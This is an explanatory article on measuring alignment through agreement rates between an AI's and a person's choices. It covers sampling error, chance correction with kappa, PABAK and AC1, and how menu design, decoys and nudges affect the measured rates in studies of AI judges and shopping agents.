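# Agreement rates between an AI's choices and a person's own choices, and what they can show about alignment

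## What is an agreement rate, and what is it used for?

A person and an AI agent each choose from the same 13 menus. They pick the same option from 10 of them, so their agreement rate is 10 out of 13, or 77%.

An agreement rate is the share of choice problems in which an AI picks the option that a person picks. Some papers call it the match rate, and others call it accuracy. Researchers use it to judge whether an AI is aligned with that person, meaning roughly that the AI acts as the person would want it to. It is appealing partly because researchers can calculate it from the two sets of choices alone, as long as the AI and the person chose from the same options. They don't need a theory of what the person wants or a view of the AI's inner workings.

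Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, ran an experiment of this kind. Participants first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, such as a sure payment and a chance of a larger one, and then wrote instructions for an AI that would later choose for them. The researchers gave either the choices or the instructions to a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, and had it choose from 13 new pairs. The participants chose from the new pairs too. The researchers didn't tell them that these choices would be used to judge the AI's, because participants who knew might have tried to follow their own instructions. The AI's picks could determine a participant's bonus.

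### Choices, preferences and utility

A menu is the set of options available in one choice problem, and a choice is the act of picking one of them. Choices are easier to observe than preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparison in which someone ranks X above Y. A utility is a number assigned to each option so that preferred options have higher numbers. If someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, the utilities could be 3, 2 and 1 or 300, 2 and 1, because only their order matters here. Measuring how much the person loses by getting coffee instead of tea requires a scale on which the differences between the numbers also matter. Economists usually build such a scale from choices between gambles.

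A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from choices. Under the simplest rule, X counts as at least as good as Y if the person picked X from a menu that also included Y. This rule can lead to a wrong inference. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a dinner guest named Erna politely turns down the last piece of fruit in the basket, an apple. She would have taken the apple if there had also been an orange. An observer who saw only her refusal would conclude that she prefers nothing to an apple.

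A stated preference is one a person reports in words or ratings, like the written instructions in the lottery experiment. These reports can also leave out things the person cares about. Ellis and Huang imagine a traveller who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets an itinerary with an extremely long layover. The traveller would have wanted to avoid this but never ruled it out.

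An agreement rate compares choices with choices. Any conclusion about preferences is a further inference, whichever way the AI learned about the person.

### The formula and its sampling error

To compute the rate, score each menu 1 if the AI and the person pick the same option and 0 if they do not, then take the average:

A = (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ) / n

Here n is the number of menus and each m is the score on one menu. Every menu has the same weight, so a mismatch between two nearly identical lotteries lowers the rate as much as a mismatch the person would regret for years. A menu of two options also counts as much as a menu of 150, although two unrelated choosers will often agree on the short menu and almost never on the long one.

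Thirteen menus are a small sample of the choices that a person might face. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a paper on the statistics of testing language models, treats test questions as random draws from a much larger population of possible questions and recommends printing a standard error beside each score. The standard error estimates how far a score would typically stray from its long-run value if one drew a fresh set of questions. For a proportion, the usual formula is

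SE = √(A × (1 − A) / n)

With A = 0.77 and n = 13, the expression under the root is about 0.0137, so the standard error is 0.117, or about 12 percentage points, which is large. One more match would have raised the rate to 85%, and one fewer would have lowered it to 69%.

A common way to calculate a 95% interval is to go about two standard errors either side of the measured rate, which here gives 54% to almost 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) advises against this method for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. In the paper's simulations, the method's intervals were too narrow. Even with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an older formula that works better for small samples. For 10 matches out of 13, the Wilson interval runs from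 about 50%, the rate expected from choosing at random on two-option menus, to 92%.

The usual standard error formula fails for a perfect score. An AI that matches the person's choice on all 13 menus gets a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that its true agreement rate is certain to be 100%. The Wilson interval for the same result runs from 77% to 100%.

Halving the standard error takes four times as many menus, so 52 menus would still leave it at about 6 points. Estimating one person's rate to within 5 points either way, at 95% confidence, would take around 270 menus, and few people would answer that many carefully.

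Averages over many people are much steadier than one person's score, so a study can report a precise mean even though each person's score is imprecise. Ellis and Huang analysed 267 participants, but they all faced the same 13 new menus, and adding people does not make up for a shortage of menus. The menus were also not independent draws, because six of them came in two groups of three, each built from related lotteries. If an AI misreads a person on one menu in such a group, it may well misread them on the others, and then 12 points understates the error.

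### An agent, an adviser or a simulation

The harm from a mismatch depends on the AI's job. *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment* (Suleymanov, 2026) describes a shift from assisted choice to delegated choice. A recommender system filters and ranks options but leaves the final choice to the user, while an AI agent makes that choice itself. When an agent's pick differs from the person's, the person gets the wrong thing, such as a nonrefundable ticket they didn't want.

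An adviser only recommends, and the person can ignore the advice. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025), a study of how language models affect the diversity of people's choices, used prompts that gave the model a summary description of a person and a list of 150 items, and asked it to name the ones it would recommend that the person experience next. A mismatch matters less here, and may even be welcome, since an adviser that only names what the person would have picked anyway is not much help. If people see the recommendation before they choose, a high agreement rate may reflect persuasion, so a researcher has to collect their own choices first.

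A simulation predicts what a person would choose for somebody else's use, usually a researcher's. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, gave a language model material such as a person's interview transcript, and told it to imitate that person. Many people call such a model a digital twin. In the survey part of the study, accuracy meant that the model chose the same answer as the person. Researchers hope to use these simulations to pilot surveys and policies before trying them on real people. A single wrong answer harms nobody, but errors that all lean the same way distort the results for the whole sample.

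### What people infer from a high rate

A high agreement rate can suggest that an AI can predict a person's choices, that it would serve that person well, or that it shares their preferences. One of these can be true without the others. For example, an advertiser's model may predict very well what somebody will click on without serving them at all.

Prediction is the closest of the three to what the rate measures, but the evidence has to come from menus that the AI has not already seen the person answer. Even new menus can be easy to predict. In two of the 13 new menus in the lottery experiment, one lottery clearly dominated the other or had a much higher average payment, and an AI that knows nothing about a person will match nearly everybody on those. To credit the AI with knowledge of this person, we need to know how well a prediction with no personal information would have done, and how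 often the person would repeat their own choice on another day.

Whether the AI would serve the person depends on how much the person loses when their choices differ, which the agreement rate doesn't measure. Suppose two agents each match a person on 10 menus out of 13, so their agreement rates are identical. One agent's three mistakes cost the person a few cents each, while the other's include booking a flight in the wrong week. Regret is the value the person loses when the AI picks something worse than the best option on the menu. Measuring it requires utilities that show how much the person prefers one option to another, as well as which one they prefer.

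People's choices also may not be good for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes between views that define welfare as material conditions, as getting what one wishes for, or as a state of mind such as happiness. Only the view based on wishes refers to preferences in the ordinary sense, and its defenders usually want to exclude misinformed or self-defeating ones. An agent that corrects a person's mistake may serve that person better than one that copies it, but the agreement rate will count the correction as a failure.

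Shared preferences are the hardest of the three to establish. Suleymanov points out that an AI whose preferences differ from a person's will still make closely matching choices if it nearly always follows the person's preferences instead of its own. Suleymanov calls the probability of following the person "compliance". A small drop in compliance could hurt the person badly if the AI's own preferences are very different, but would make no difference if they are the same. Telling these cases apart takes evidence about how the AI chooses when it is not following the person, which a single agreement rate does not provide.

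Some philosophers would object to the idea that an AI can have preferences, because they think preferences are states of mind, which a machine lacks however regular its choices. Behaviourists hold that a preference is just a pattern in choices, so two choosers who agreed on every possible menu would have the same preferences by definition. This view is the most favourable to using agreement rates, but 13 menus are only a small fraction of all possible menus.

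### A strong reading: the subway-flood study

Some researchers go further and read a high rate as a sign that the person and the model reach their choices in a similar way. In *Computational Modeling of Human Adaptation in Urban Infrastructure Management under Extreme Conditions*, Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026) had 51 people play dispatchers in a simulated subway flood. In each round, players saw the water levels at two stations, estimated the hidden level on the track between them, and then let a train through or stopped it. They lost 50 points if a train was trapped and 10 if they stopped one. The researchers also ran a cognitive model, not a language model, on the same rounds. It stores past rounds as memories, retrieves those that resemble the present round, and takes the action with the better remembered score.

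The researchers computed the agreement rate for each of ten episodes. It began at 39%, peaked at 63% in the middle of the game, dropped to 47% after a wave of trapped trains and recovered to 59%. They interpret a high rate as a sign that the person is "processing information and assessing risk similarly" to the model, and a low rate as a sign that the two reason differently.

The numbers only weakly support that interpretation. With two options, random choices would agree with the players half the time, so the peak is 13 points above chance. The researchers' explanation of the first episode also weakens the interpretation. They attribute the 39% agreement to different starting points. The model had trained on severe floods and preferred to deny passage, while the players saw low water and let the trains through. So a chooser who reasons in the same way from different memories can score low.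 Conversely, a crude rule such as "deny passage when either station is above a certain mark" uses no memory, but it could match the players well whenever the water level makes the decision obvious.

The water-level estimates are better evidence in this study because they show a judgment that informs the decision. After the wave of trapped trains, the players' estimates got worse while the model's kept improving, which suggests that something other than remembered experience was affecting the players. This is evidence that the players and the model differed. Similar evidence that they were alike would have to show them making the same errors, not just errors of the same average size. *XChoice* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) raises the general objection that agreement on outcomes does not reveal whether a language model and a person weigh the same factors in the same way. It proposes fitting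 one decision model to both sets of choices and comparing the weights.

### Agreement with whom?

All of this concerns agreement with one person's own choices. Many published figures that look similar instead measure agreement with a majority vote or an expert's label, and those rates can be very different.

Suppose three people split two to one on every menu, with the same person always in the minority. An AI that always sides with the majority scores 100% against the majority vote, but it averages 67% against the three individuals and scores zero against the dissenter. The gap is smaller in real data from *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), a paper on structured reasoning in language models, in which people judged which of two arguments was more persuasive. Pairs of individuals agreed 56% of the time, while a language model agreed with the majority 72% of the time. This doesn't show that the model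 understood any one of those people better than the others did, because a majority vote averages out the individual quirks that make a single person hard to match.

The same thing can happen in a formal test. *AltRA-Test* (2026) proposes a test of whether a language model can stand in for human annotators. In a simulation with a larger and a smaller group of annotators with different perspectives, a model that followed the larger group usually passed. When the larger group dominated the pool, a model that followed the smaller group rarely passed, however faithfully it represented that group. The paper recommends variants of the test for researchers who want each perspective represented.

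When a model's label differs from a human expert's, either may be wrong, or the text may allow both readings, as Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) point out in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. They had 13 language models and three doctoral students classify the same political texts using the same written rules. There are no such rules for a person's choice between lotteries or holidays. If someone takes the sure payment, that choice is the standard for measuring agreement with them, even if most people and every finance expert would have gambled.

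The subway game shows how much the standards can differ. Lou and colleagues also compared the players' choices with the mathematically best action in each round. Even in their best episode, the players took that action only 49% of the time, so an AI that always took it would have disagreed with them in more than half of the rounds.

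## How much agreement would chance produce?

An AI that knows nothing about a person will still sometimes choose the same option as that person. Chance agreement is the rate to expect when their choices are unrelated. Without that figure, it is hard to say whether an agreement rate of 77% is impressive.

The simplest version of chance is an AI that picks every option with equal probability. With m options, it matches the person's choice with probability 1/m, which is 50% for two options, 20% for five and less than 1% for 150. The person's habits don't change this rate. Even if they always take the first option, the AI will pick it one time in m on average.

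An AI guessing at random on 13 pairs of lotteries would match the person's choices 6.5 times on average. Ten matches is above that average, but random guessing would produce 10 or more about one time in 22.

When menus differ in length, the overall chance rate is the average of the chance rates for each menu. If half the menus have two options and half have five, chance agreement is (50% + 20%) / 2 = 35%. Averaging the lengths first gives 3.5 options and a chance rate of 29%, which is too low.

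An agent with a lower agreement rate can be further above chance if its menus are longer. One that matches a person on 60% of pairs is 10 percentage points above guessing, while one that matches on 50% of five-option menus is 30 points above it. A single rate for a mixed test can also hide differences between menu lengths. An agent that scores 35% on the mixed test above might be guessing throughout, or it might match the person on 70% of the pairs and none of the longer menus. Reporting a separate rate for each menu length is safer.

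### Cohen's kappa

People and language models rarely choose every option equally often. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction for chance agreement that accounts for how often each chooser picks each option.

Suppose a person and an AI answer the same series of yes-or-no questions. The person says yes on a share p of them and the AI on a share q. If their answers are unrelated, both will say yes on a share pq and both will say no on a share (1 − p)(1 − q), so chance agreement is

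C = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

With two or more possible answers, C is calculated by multiplying the two choosers' shares for each answer and adding the results. If both say yes to 80% of yes-or-no questions, C is 0.64 + 0.04, or 68%. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, an introduction to the method, has an example of two observers who agree on 68% of cases even though their ratings are completely independent of each other. That rate may not sound much worse than another pair's 80%.

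Cohen then put the result on a scale. The most that two choosers can gain over chance is 1 − C, and what they actually gain is A − C, where A is the agreement rate. Cohen's kappa is the actual gain divided by the largest possible gain:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, chance agreement gives 0, and anything below chance gives a negative number. For 10 matches on 13 pairs, with chance at 50%, kappa is 0.54. Converting to kappa doubles the sampling error here, so the Wilson interval of 50% to 92% becomes a kappa of 0 to 0.84.

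The same agreement rate can produce very different kappas. When two choosers agree on 85% of their choices between options A and B, kappa depends on how often each picks A. If each picks A half the time, chance agreement (C) is 50% and kappa is 0.70. If each picks A 90% of the time, C is 82% and kappa is 0.17.

Suppose a person and an AI face the same 200 pairs of options, one safe and one risky, and each chooses the safe option on 180 pairs. If they agree on 85% of the pairs, they both choose safe on 165, both choose risky on 5, and differ on 30. The AI therefore picks the risky option 20 times, and the person makes the same choice on only 5 of those pairs. If each had split their choices evenly between safe and risky, with the same 85% agreement, the AI would have picked the risky option 100 times and the person would have made the same choice on 85 of them.

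### The dispute over skewed answers

Many researchers think that kappa is too low when answers are skewed. In *High agreement but low Kappa*, Feinstein and Cicchetti (1990) called it a paradox that two raters can agree on most cases and still get a low kappa. With agreement fixed at 85%, kappa falls slowly at first, from 0.70 at an even split to 0.64 when each chooser gives the more common answer 70% of the time, then to 0.53 at 80% and 0.17 at 90%.

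*Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) gives an extreme example. Two raters decide whether each of 125 people has some trait. They both say yes for 118 people and disagree about the other seven, so they agree 94.4% of the time, but Cohen's kappa is −0.02. Gwet argues that these raters should get a high score, and that the problem is how kappa estimates chance agreement.

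The low score has some merit, though. Whenever one rater said no, the other said yes, so anyone trying to identify the people without the trait would learn nothing from their agreement.

How much of this agreement should count as chance depends on why the ratings are skewed. If nearly all of those people really had the trait, the raters were mostly right, and it seems unfair to attribute their agreement to chance. If both raters say yes out of habit, they would have agreed just as often about any other 125 people. It's impossible to tell from the counts alone which of these happened, so each alternative to kappa relies on an assumption about it.

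Scott's pi, from 1955, estimates chance agreement from the two choosers' pooled answers, assuming that both pick each option at the same rate. Kappa uses each chooser's own rates. Suppose a person takes the safe option 70% of the time, an AI takes it 30% of the time, and they agree on 60% of menus. Kappa is 0.31 and Scott's pi is 0.20. If both had split their choices evenly and agreed just as often, both statistics would be 0.20. Kappa is therefore higher because the AI leans the opposite way from the person, which is an odd reason for a higher score when the AI is supposed to act for that person.

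Prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) is calculated as if guesses fell evenly on all the answers, regardless of how often each chooser picks each answer. With two answers, chance agreement is always 50%, so PABAK ranks agents that took the same two-option test in the same order as their raw agreement rates.

Gwet's alternative, AC1, assumes that raters usually know the answer and guess only on some of the cases. With two possible answers, they agree half the time when at least one of them guesses. Nobody can observe how often this happens, so Gwet estimates it from the answers, treating a more even split as a sign of more guessing. Chance agreement is then 2p(1 − p), where p is the pooled share of yes answers. It is at most 50% and shrinks as the answers become more skewed, whereas kappa's chance term grows.

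All four statistics equal 0.70 when two choosers agree 85% of the time and split their answers evenly. When both give the same answer 90% of the time, they come apart:

| Statistic | Assumption about chance | Chance agreement | Score at 85% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Each chooser has separate habits | 82% | 0.17 |
| Scott's pi | Both choosers have the same habits | 82% | 0.17 |
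| PABAK | Guesses fall evenly on all answers | 50% | 0.70 |
| AC1 | Skewed answers mean little guessing | 18% | 0.82 |

### When the statistics rank agents differently

Suppose the person in the table takes the safe option on 90% of menus, and a second AI takes it every time. The second AI agrees with the person 90% of the time, compared with 85% for the first AI. It also scores higher than the first AI on PABAK (0.80) and AC1 (0.89), but its kappa is zero.

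Which AI is better depends on what it is for. The second makes fewer mistakes as an agent, but it shows no sign of being able to predict which menus this person will gamble on. The first can do that at least slightly.

A more serious problem with AC1 is that it can be high even when two choosers are unrelated. Two unrelated choosers who each take the safe option 90% of the time will agree on 82% of menus and have an AC1 of 0.78. Their kappa would be zero, as it should be. Kappa is therefore the better statistic for judging whether two choosers are related, as long as the raw agreement rate and both choosers' answer shares appear next to it.

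These reversals also occur in real data. *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* applied both statistics to clinicians' diagnoses of personality disorders. For schizoid personality disorder, one pair of clinicians had a higher kappa than another pair (0.737 versus 0.600) but a lower AC1 (0.820 versus 0.840).

*When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (Gun, 2026) shows kappa and AC1 moving in opposite directions for the same AI systems. Four language models looked for debt covenants (financial limits that lenders impose) in 15,600 company annual reports. Gun first counted only what the models found in the main body of each report, then added what they found in the attached loan documents. This raised the share of reports that each model flagged from about 21% to about 24%, but hardly changed how often the models disagreed. Kappa rose for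 all six pairs of models and AC1 fell for all six, because the answers had become slightly less skewed, which lowered chance agreement under kappa and raised it under AC1.

Some researchers choose a statistic because they expect skewed answers. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026), two people compared 200 pairs of AI answers, and in most pairs the two answers were about equally good. The two people agreed on 92% of the pairs. The paper reports a PABAK of 0.840 and an AC1 of 0.918 instead of kappa, which would have been about 0.1 or lower. Omitting kappa is reasonable here because the answers were similar, but the 0.918 alone doesn't show that in 183 of the 184 agreements, both people had called the answers equivalent.

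### "Option A" means something different each time

Kappa comes from tasks in which each label has a fixed meaning, so a "yes" means the same thing for the first patient as for the hundredth. But when the task is to choose from a series of menus, option A may be a sure $10 on the first menu and a week in Lisbon on the next.

A researcher can still calculate kappa by treating the positions, first and second, as the answers. This corrects for any habit of picking whatever comes first, which some language models have. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, asked 21 models which of two AI answers was better, presenting each pair in both orders. A model without this habit would pick each position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.2 points of that, but Qwen 3 8B was off by 19 points. Qwen was also extremely consistent between runs, so repeating the test would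 not have exposed the problem.

Kappa computed over positions does not correct for agreement that arises because some options are more popular than others. If 90% of people prefer the same option in each pair, two strangers will agree on about 82% of the pairs just because each usually likes what most people like. When the order of the options is shuffled, each stranger picks the first position half the time, so chance agreement over positions is 50% and kappa is 0.64.

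The order of the options can also hide real agreement. RewardBench, one of the tests that Norman and colleagues used, consists of pairs of answers in which people have marked one as better. Its standard loading program always put the better answer first. Because the human choice never varied, every AI judge got a kappa of zero, however often it picked the better answer. After the researchers shuffled the order, the kappas on the same pairs ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

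One solution is to use labels that keep their meaning, such as "safe" and "risky" for lotteries. But kappa can then correct for too much. If an AI has learned that a person nearly always takes the safe option, it has learned something true about them, yet kappa would treat the resulting matches as chance.

Another way is to estimate chance separately for each menu, using the choices of many other people. If 70% of them choose one option and 30% the other, two people picked at random will agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A stricter baseline is to always pick the most popular option, which would match 70% of people on this menu. Both methods need data from many people, which a study of one person and one AI doesn't have.

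### The study of 21 AI judges

Norman and colleagues made the largest comparison so far of raw agreement and kappa in AI judges. In March and April 2026, they collected about 541,000 judgments from nine companies' models. Besides RewardBench, they used MT-Bench, which has 2,391 comparisons labelled by human experts, and JudgeBench, which has 350 items labelled for factual or logical correctness. All three measure agreement with a test's labels rather than with one person's own choices, but the statistical problem is the same.

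On MT-Bench, the models agreed with the experts between 79% and 85% of the time, but their kappas ranged from only 0.38 to 0.51. The average gap between raw agreement and kappa was 39 points on MT-Bench, 24 on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench. The models also ranked differently on the two measures. Claude Sonnet 4 was sixth of the 21 models on MT-Bench by raw agreement and thirteenth by kappa.

The researchers conclude that raw agreement makes AI judges look much better than they are. They attribute the large gap on MT-Bench to its three labels (first answer better, second answer better, or tie), which they describe as balanced. They argue that balanced labels put chance agreement at about one third, and that 85% agreement then corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48.

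That doesn't fit the formula. With 85% agreement and chance at one third, kappa is (0.85 − 0.33) / 0.67, or about 0.78. To find the chance agreement that the published numbers imply, rearrange the formula:

C = (A − κ) / (1 − κ) = (0.85 − 0.48) / 0.52 = 0.71

Chance agreement could reach 71% only if the experts and the model favored the same label and each used it at least 71% of the time.

A likelier explanation is that the two statistics cover different sets of comparisons. The paper's raw agreement leaves out every comparison that the human experts called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. Suppose a fifth of the human labels were ties and the model never called a tie. If it agreed with 85% of the remaining labels, it would agree with only 68% of all labels. Chance agreement over all the labels would be 40%, and kappa would be 0.47, very close to the published figures.

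RewardBench supports this explanation. Its human labels contain no ties, and Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with 94.4% of them. With chance agreement at 50%, the formula gives a kappa of 0.89, which is the value the paper reports.

So the advice to report kappa is sound, but the 39-point gap doesn't measure how much chance inflates agreement. In the made-up example, 17 of the 38 points come from putting the ties back in. Without the ties, 85% agreement on balanced labels would give a kappa of about 0.70. Comparing a raw rate with a kappa isolates the effect of chance only if both describe the same menus.

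### Comparing errors one by one

Chance agreement can be high even when neither chooser is guessing. If two choosers each get 95% of questions right, they must agree at least 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 questions, each gets 50 wrong, so they disagree on at most 100, even if they never get the same question wrong.

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to explain a measure called error consistency. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) introduced the measure to compare people with image-recognition networks trial by trial. The idea of predicting individual responses goes back to the psychologist David Green's 1964 work on hearing.

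Error consistency is kappa applied to whether each answer was right or wrong. It compares how often two choosers are both right or both wrong with the rate expected from their accuracies if their errors were unrelated. For two choosers who are each 95% accurate, the expected rate is 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%. If they were both right or both wrong on 90% of questions, they would be slightly below chance, with a kappa of −0.05.

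In the 2020 study, people and networks saw the same altered images and sorted them into 16 categories, such as cars and chairs. Some images combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Two people typically had an error consistency of 0.33 on these images, while a person and a standard network called ResNet-50 had only 0.07. The networks were much more consistent with each other, and one pair reached 0.79 on line drawings. The researchers concluded that people and the networks very probably recognised objects in different ways.

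By 2021 the best networks matched or beat people's accuracy on most of the 17 sets of distorted images in the later study, but they still tended to make different mistakes from people. Training on much larger sets of images often narrowed this difference. Those networks are now old, so we can infer little about current AI from these results. But they show that two choosers can become equally accurate without getting the same questions wrong.

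The subway-flood study lacked this kind of evidence, since it compared only the average size of the players' and the model's errors. Such evidence is harder to collect for personal choices, because a choice between two holidays has no right answer. One substitute would be to check whether the AI and the person reject the most popular option on the same menus.

### Related, but why?

A kappa well above zero is evidence that the AI's choices and the person's are related, but it doesn't show why. The AI may have learned the person's tastes, both may choose what most people would choose, or the person may have seen the AI's recommendation before choosing. Kappa can't distinguish these explanations because it is calculated only from the table of matches and mismatches, which can be the same in all three cases.

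Even matching errors don't prove that two choosers are using the same strategy. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann call them a necessary condition for this, but not a sufficient one. Their example is Quicksort and Mergesort, two computer programs that sort a list by different methods and always produce the same result.

Gun's study of annual reports shows how a shared cause can produce agreement on wrong answers. Four language models read the same extracts under the same instructions. Two other language models then read a sample of the reports in full. Gun estimated that about 5% of the reports in which all four models had found no covenant limit did contain one. The sample included 16 of these misses, each caused by a rule the four models shared, such as which passages they received. No agreement statistic could have revealed the misses, because the four models gave the same answers on those reports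 as on reports that had no limit.

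## How does the choice of menus change the rate?

Agreement can also come from the menus. Suppose a person weighs price against quality when shopping, while an AI looks only at price. A tester gives them both the same 100 pairs of products. In 80 pairs, the cheaper product is also higher quality, so they both pick it, and their agreement rate is at least 80%.

In the other 20 pairs, the better product costs more. Suppose the better product always has 10 more points of quality, and the person will pay up to $1 for each point. If it costs $12 more, the person and the AI both take the cheaper product. If it costs $3 more, the person pays the extra and the AI doesn't. A test of only $3 pairs would give the same person and AI an agreement rate of zero. By mixing $3 pairs with pairs on which the two agree, a tester could produce any score between 0 and 100%.

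Correcting for chance doesn't solve this. If all 20 of the harder pairs are $3 pairs and the order is shuffled, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.60, but kappa on the $3 pairs alone is −1. Labelling the options "cheaper" and "more expensive" works better, because an AI that always picks the cheaper product gets a kappa of zero on both tests. But the tester would have to suspect that price was the problem before choosing those labels.

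### Extra options

Longer menus lower chance agreement, but only if people might pick the added options. In one experiment in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), 501 people and their digital twins each made three imaginary purchases, one from a pair of products and two from menus of three. The twins matched people's choices 58% of the time on pairs, and 59% and 55% of the time on the two kinds of three-option menu. That is 8, 26 and 22 percentage points better than random guessing, so the twins seem to do much better on the longer menus.

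On the menus where the twins scored 59%, though, the third option was worse than one of the others and had no advantage to make up for it. If hardly anyone picks such an option, guessing at random between the other two will match people's choices about half the time. The twins beat that rate by only 9 points, about the same margin as on pairs.

When one option beats all the others, almost any sensible chooser will pick it, so a low agreement rate can reveal a fault. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on mock shop pages where the products were identical except that one was slightly cheaper or had a slightly higher rating. When one product was 1% cheaper, GPT-4o failed to choose it about a quarter of the time. When one was rated 0.1 stars higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 29% of the time. The agents made fewer mistakes when the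 differences were larger.

Irrelevant options can also affect an AI's answer. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) tested Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. Jev had to sort short texts, such as questions from bank customers, by topic. The researchers started with the right answer and the most plausible wrong one, then added unrelated topics to the list. With 255 options, the odds between the original two typically shifted by a factor of nearly three on questions where Jev had initially given them similar probabilities. Across all questions, its accuracy fell from 85% to 81%.

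### Options close in value

Two choosers with almost the same tastes can disagree often if the options are close in value. Suppose the person will pay $1 for each point of quality and a second AI will pay $1.10. When the better product has 10 more points, they disagree only if it costs between $10 and $11 more. A tester who used only pairs in that range would report an agreement rate of zero. Yet the person would lose at most $1 on each purchase, whereas the AI that looks only at price costs them $7 whenever the better product is $3 more.

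### Near-duplicates

Near-duplicates are an extreme case of options close in value, and they are a well-known problem for the Luce rule. Under this rule, a chooser picks each option with probability equal to its share of the menu's total utility. The rule implies independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), meaning that the odds of choosing a car over a bus, for example, don't depend on what else is available. *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads* (2026) recounts that Gerard Debreu gave the standard counterexample in 1960 and that transport researchers tell it with buses.

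Suppose travellers take the car half the time and a red bus half the time, and then a blue bus starts running on the same route. If the blue bus has the same utility as the red one, the Luce rule predicts that travellers will take each of the three options a third of the time. But a bus of a different colour seems to give them no reason to use the car less, so they would more plausibly still take the car half the time and each bus a quarter of the time.

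Near-duplicate options also distort the agreement rate. If a person and an AI both always prefer a bus to a car, they agree 100% of the time when the menu is a car and a red bus. If a blue bus is added and each picks a colour at random, they agree only half the time. With ten colours, they would agree 10% of the time. Kappa makes the distortion worse because chance agreement with two colours is also 50%, so kappa is zero, as if the choosers had nothing in common, even though both turned down the car every time.

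Real models don't always follow the Luce rule here. Rajput and colleagues added a paraphrase of the tempting wrong answer to questions where Jev was uncertain. The Luce rule predicted that the right answer's probability would fall from 66% to about 49%, but it fell only to 64%, so the paraphrase took most of its share from the answer it copied. On the banking questions, adding a paraphrase changed the model's top pick 15% of the time, compared with 5–6% for other added options. Many of these changes were presumably to the paraphrase itself, but an exact-match score would still count them as different picks.

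Asking Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each option removed nearly all of the menu's influence, but the model then chose the right answer 8.7 points less often. *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads* instead proposes having the model detect similar options and give them less weight.

### Decoys and compromises

Adding an option can change how people choose between the others. In the decoy effect, also called the attraction effect, people become more likely to pick option A when a third option is added that is clearly worse than A but not clearly worse than option B. Wikipedia's *Decoy effect* describes an experiment in which Dan Ariely offered students subscriptions to *The Economist*. When they could choose either online access or a more expensive package of print and online, 32% took the package. When they were also offered a print-only subscription at the same price as the package, nobody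 took print-only, but 84% took the package.

An AI that always chose the package would have agreed with 32% of the students on the first menu and 84% on the second.

In the compromise effect, a middle option becomes more popular because it has a more extreme option on each side. For example, someone who would choose a basic camera over a mid-priced one may switch to the mid-priced one when the shop also stocks a luxury model. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) traces the effect to work by Simonson in 1989.

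The digital-twin study used three-option menus to test both effects. People showed the decoy effect, but their twins didn't. People didn't show the compromise effect overall, although those who took longer to choose did. The twins moved significantly in the opposite direction to the compromise effect. The agreement rates of 55% to 59% don't show these differences. A company that used the twins to find out whether a decoy would work on its customers would probably have got the wrong answer.

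Other AI agents may respond differently. A 2025 study by Bösch found the decoy effect in agents that operate web pages, according to *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026). The evidence on people also comes mostly from laboratories. Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025) note in *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making* that relatively little work has looked for decoy effects in everyday shopping.

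Removing an unpopular option can also change how often a model picks the others. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) gives the example of asking a language model how important family is. With "not at all important" on the list, the model might give "very important" a probability of 84% and "not very important" 7%. Without it, those figures might be 75% and 15%, even though the model had given the removed option very little probability.

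### What sways AI shopping agents

Menus also differ in how they present the options. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, built ABxLab, a tool that alters web pages before an agent sees them. They gave agents 50 pairs of similar products, each product open in its own browser tab, and told them to add the best product in each pair to the shopping cart. In most trials one product had a nudge, such as a line calling it a best seller. The researchers tested 17 models in more than 80,000 trials, and had 30 people make 50 choices each from the same pairs. They then repeated the agents' test on pairs with equal ratings, and again on pairs with equal ratings and prices.

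The table shows how much each feature raised the probability of picking a product, in percentage points.

| Chooser | Seen first | Higher rating | Lower price | Lower price, equal ratings | Nudge | Nudge, equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4 | 5 | 9 | not tested | 10 | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9 | 47 | 33 | 20 | 37 | 56 |
| GPT-5 | 17 | 62 | 25 | 76 | 13 | 53 |
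| Llama 4 Maverick | 5 | 65 | 30 | 93 | 1 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 89 | 3 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

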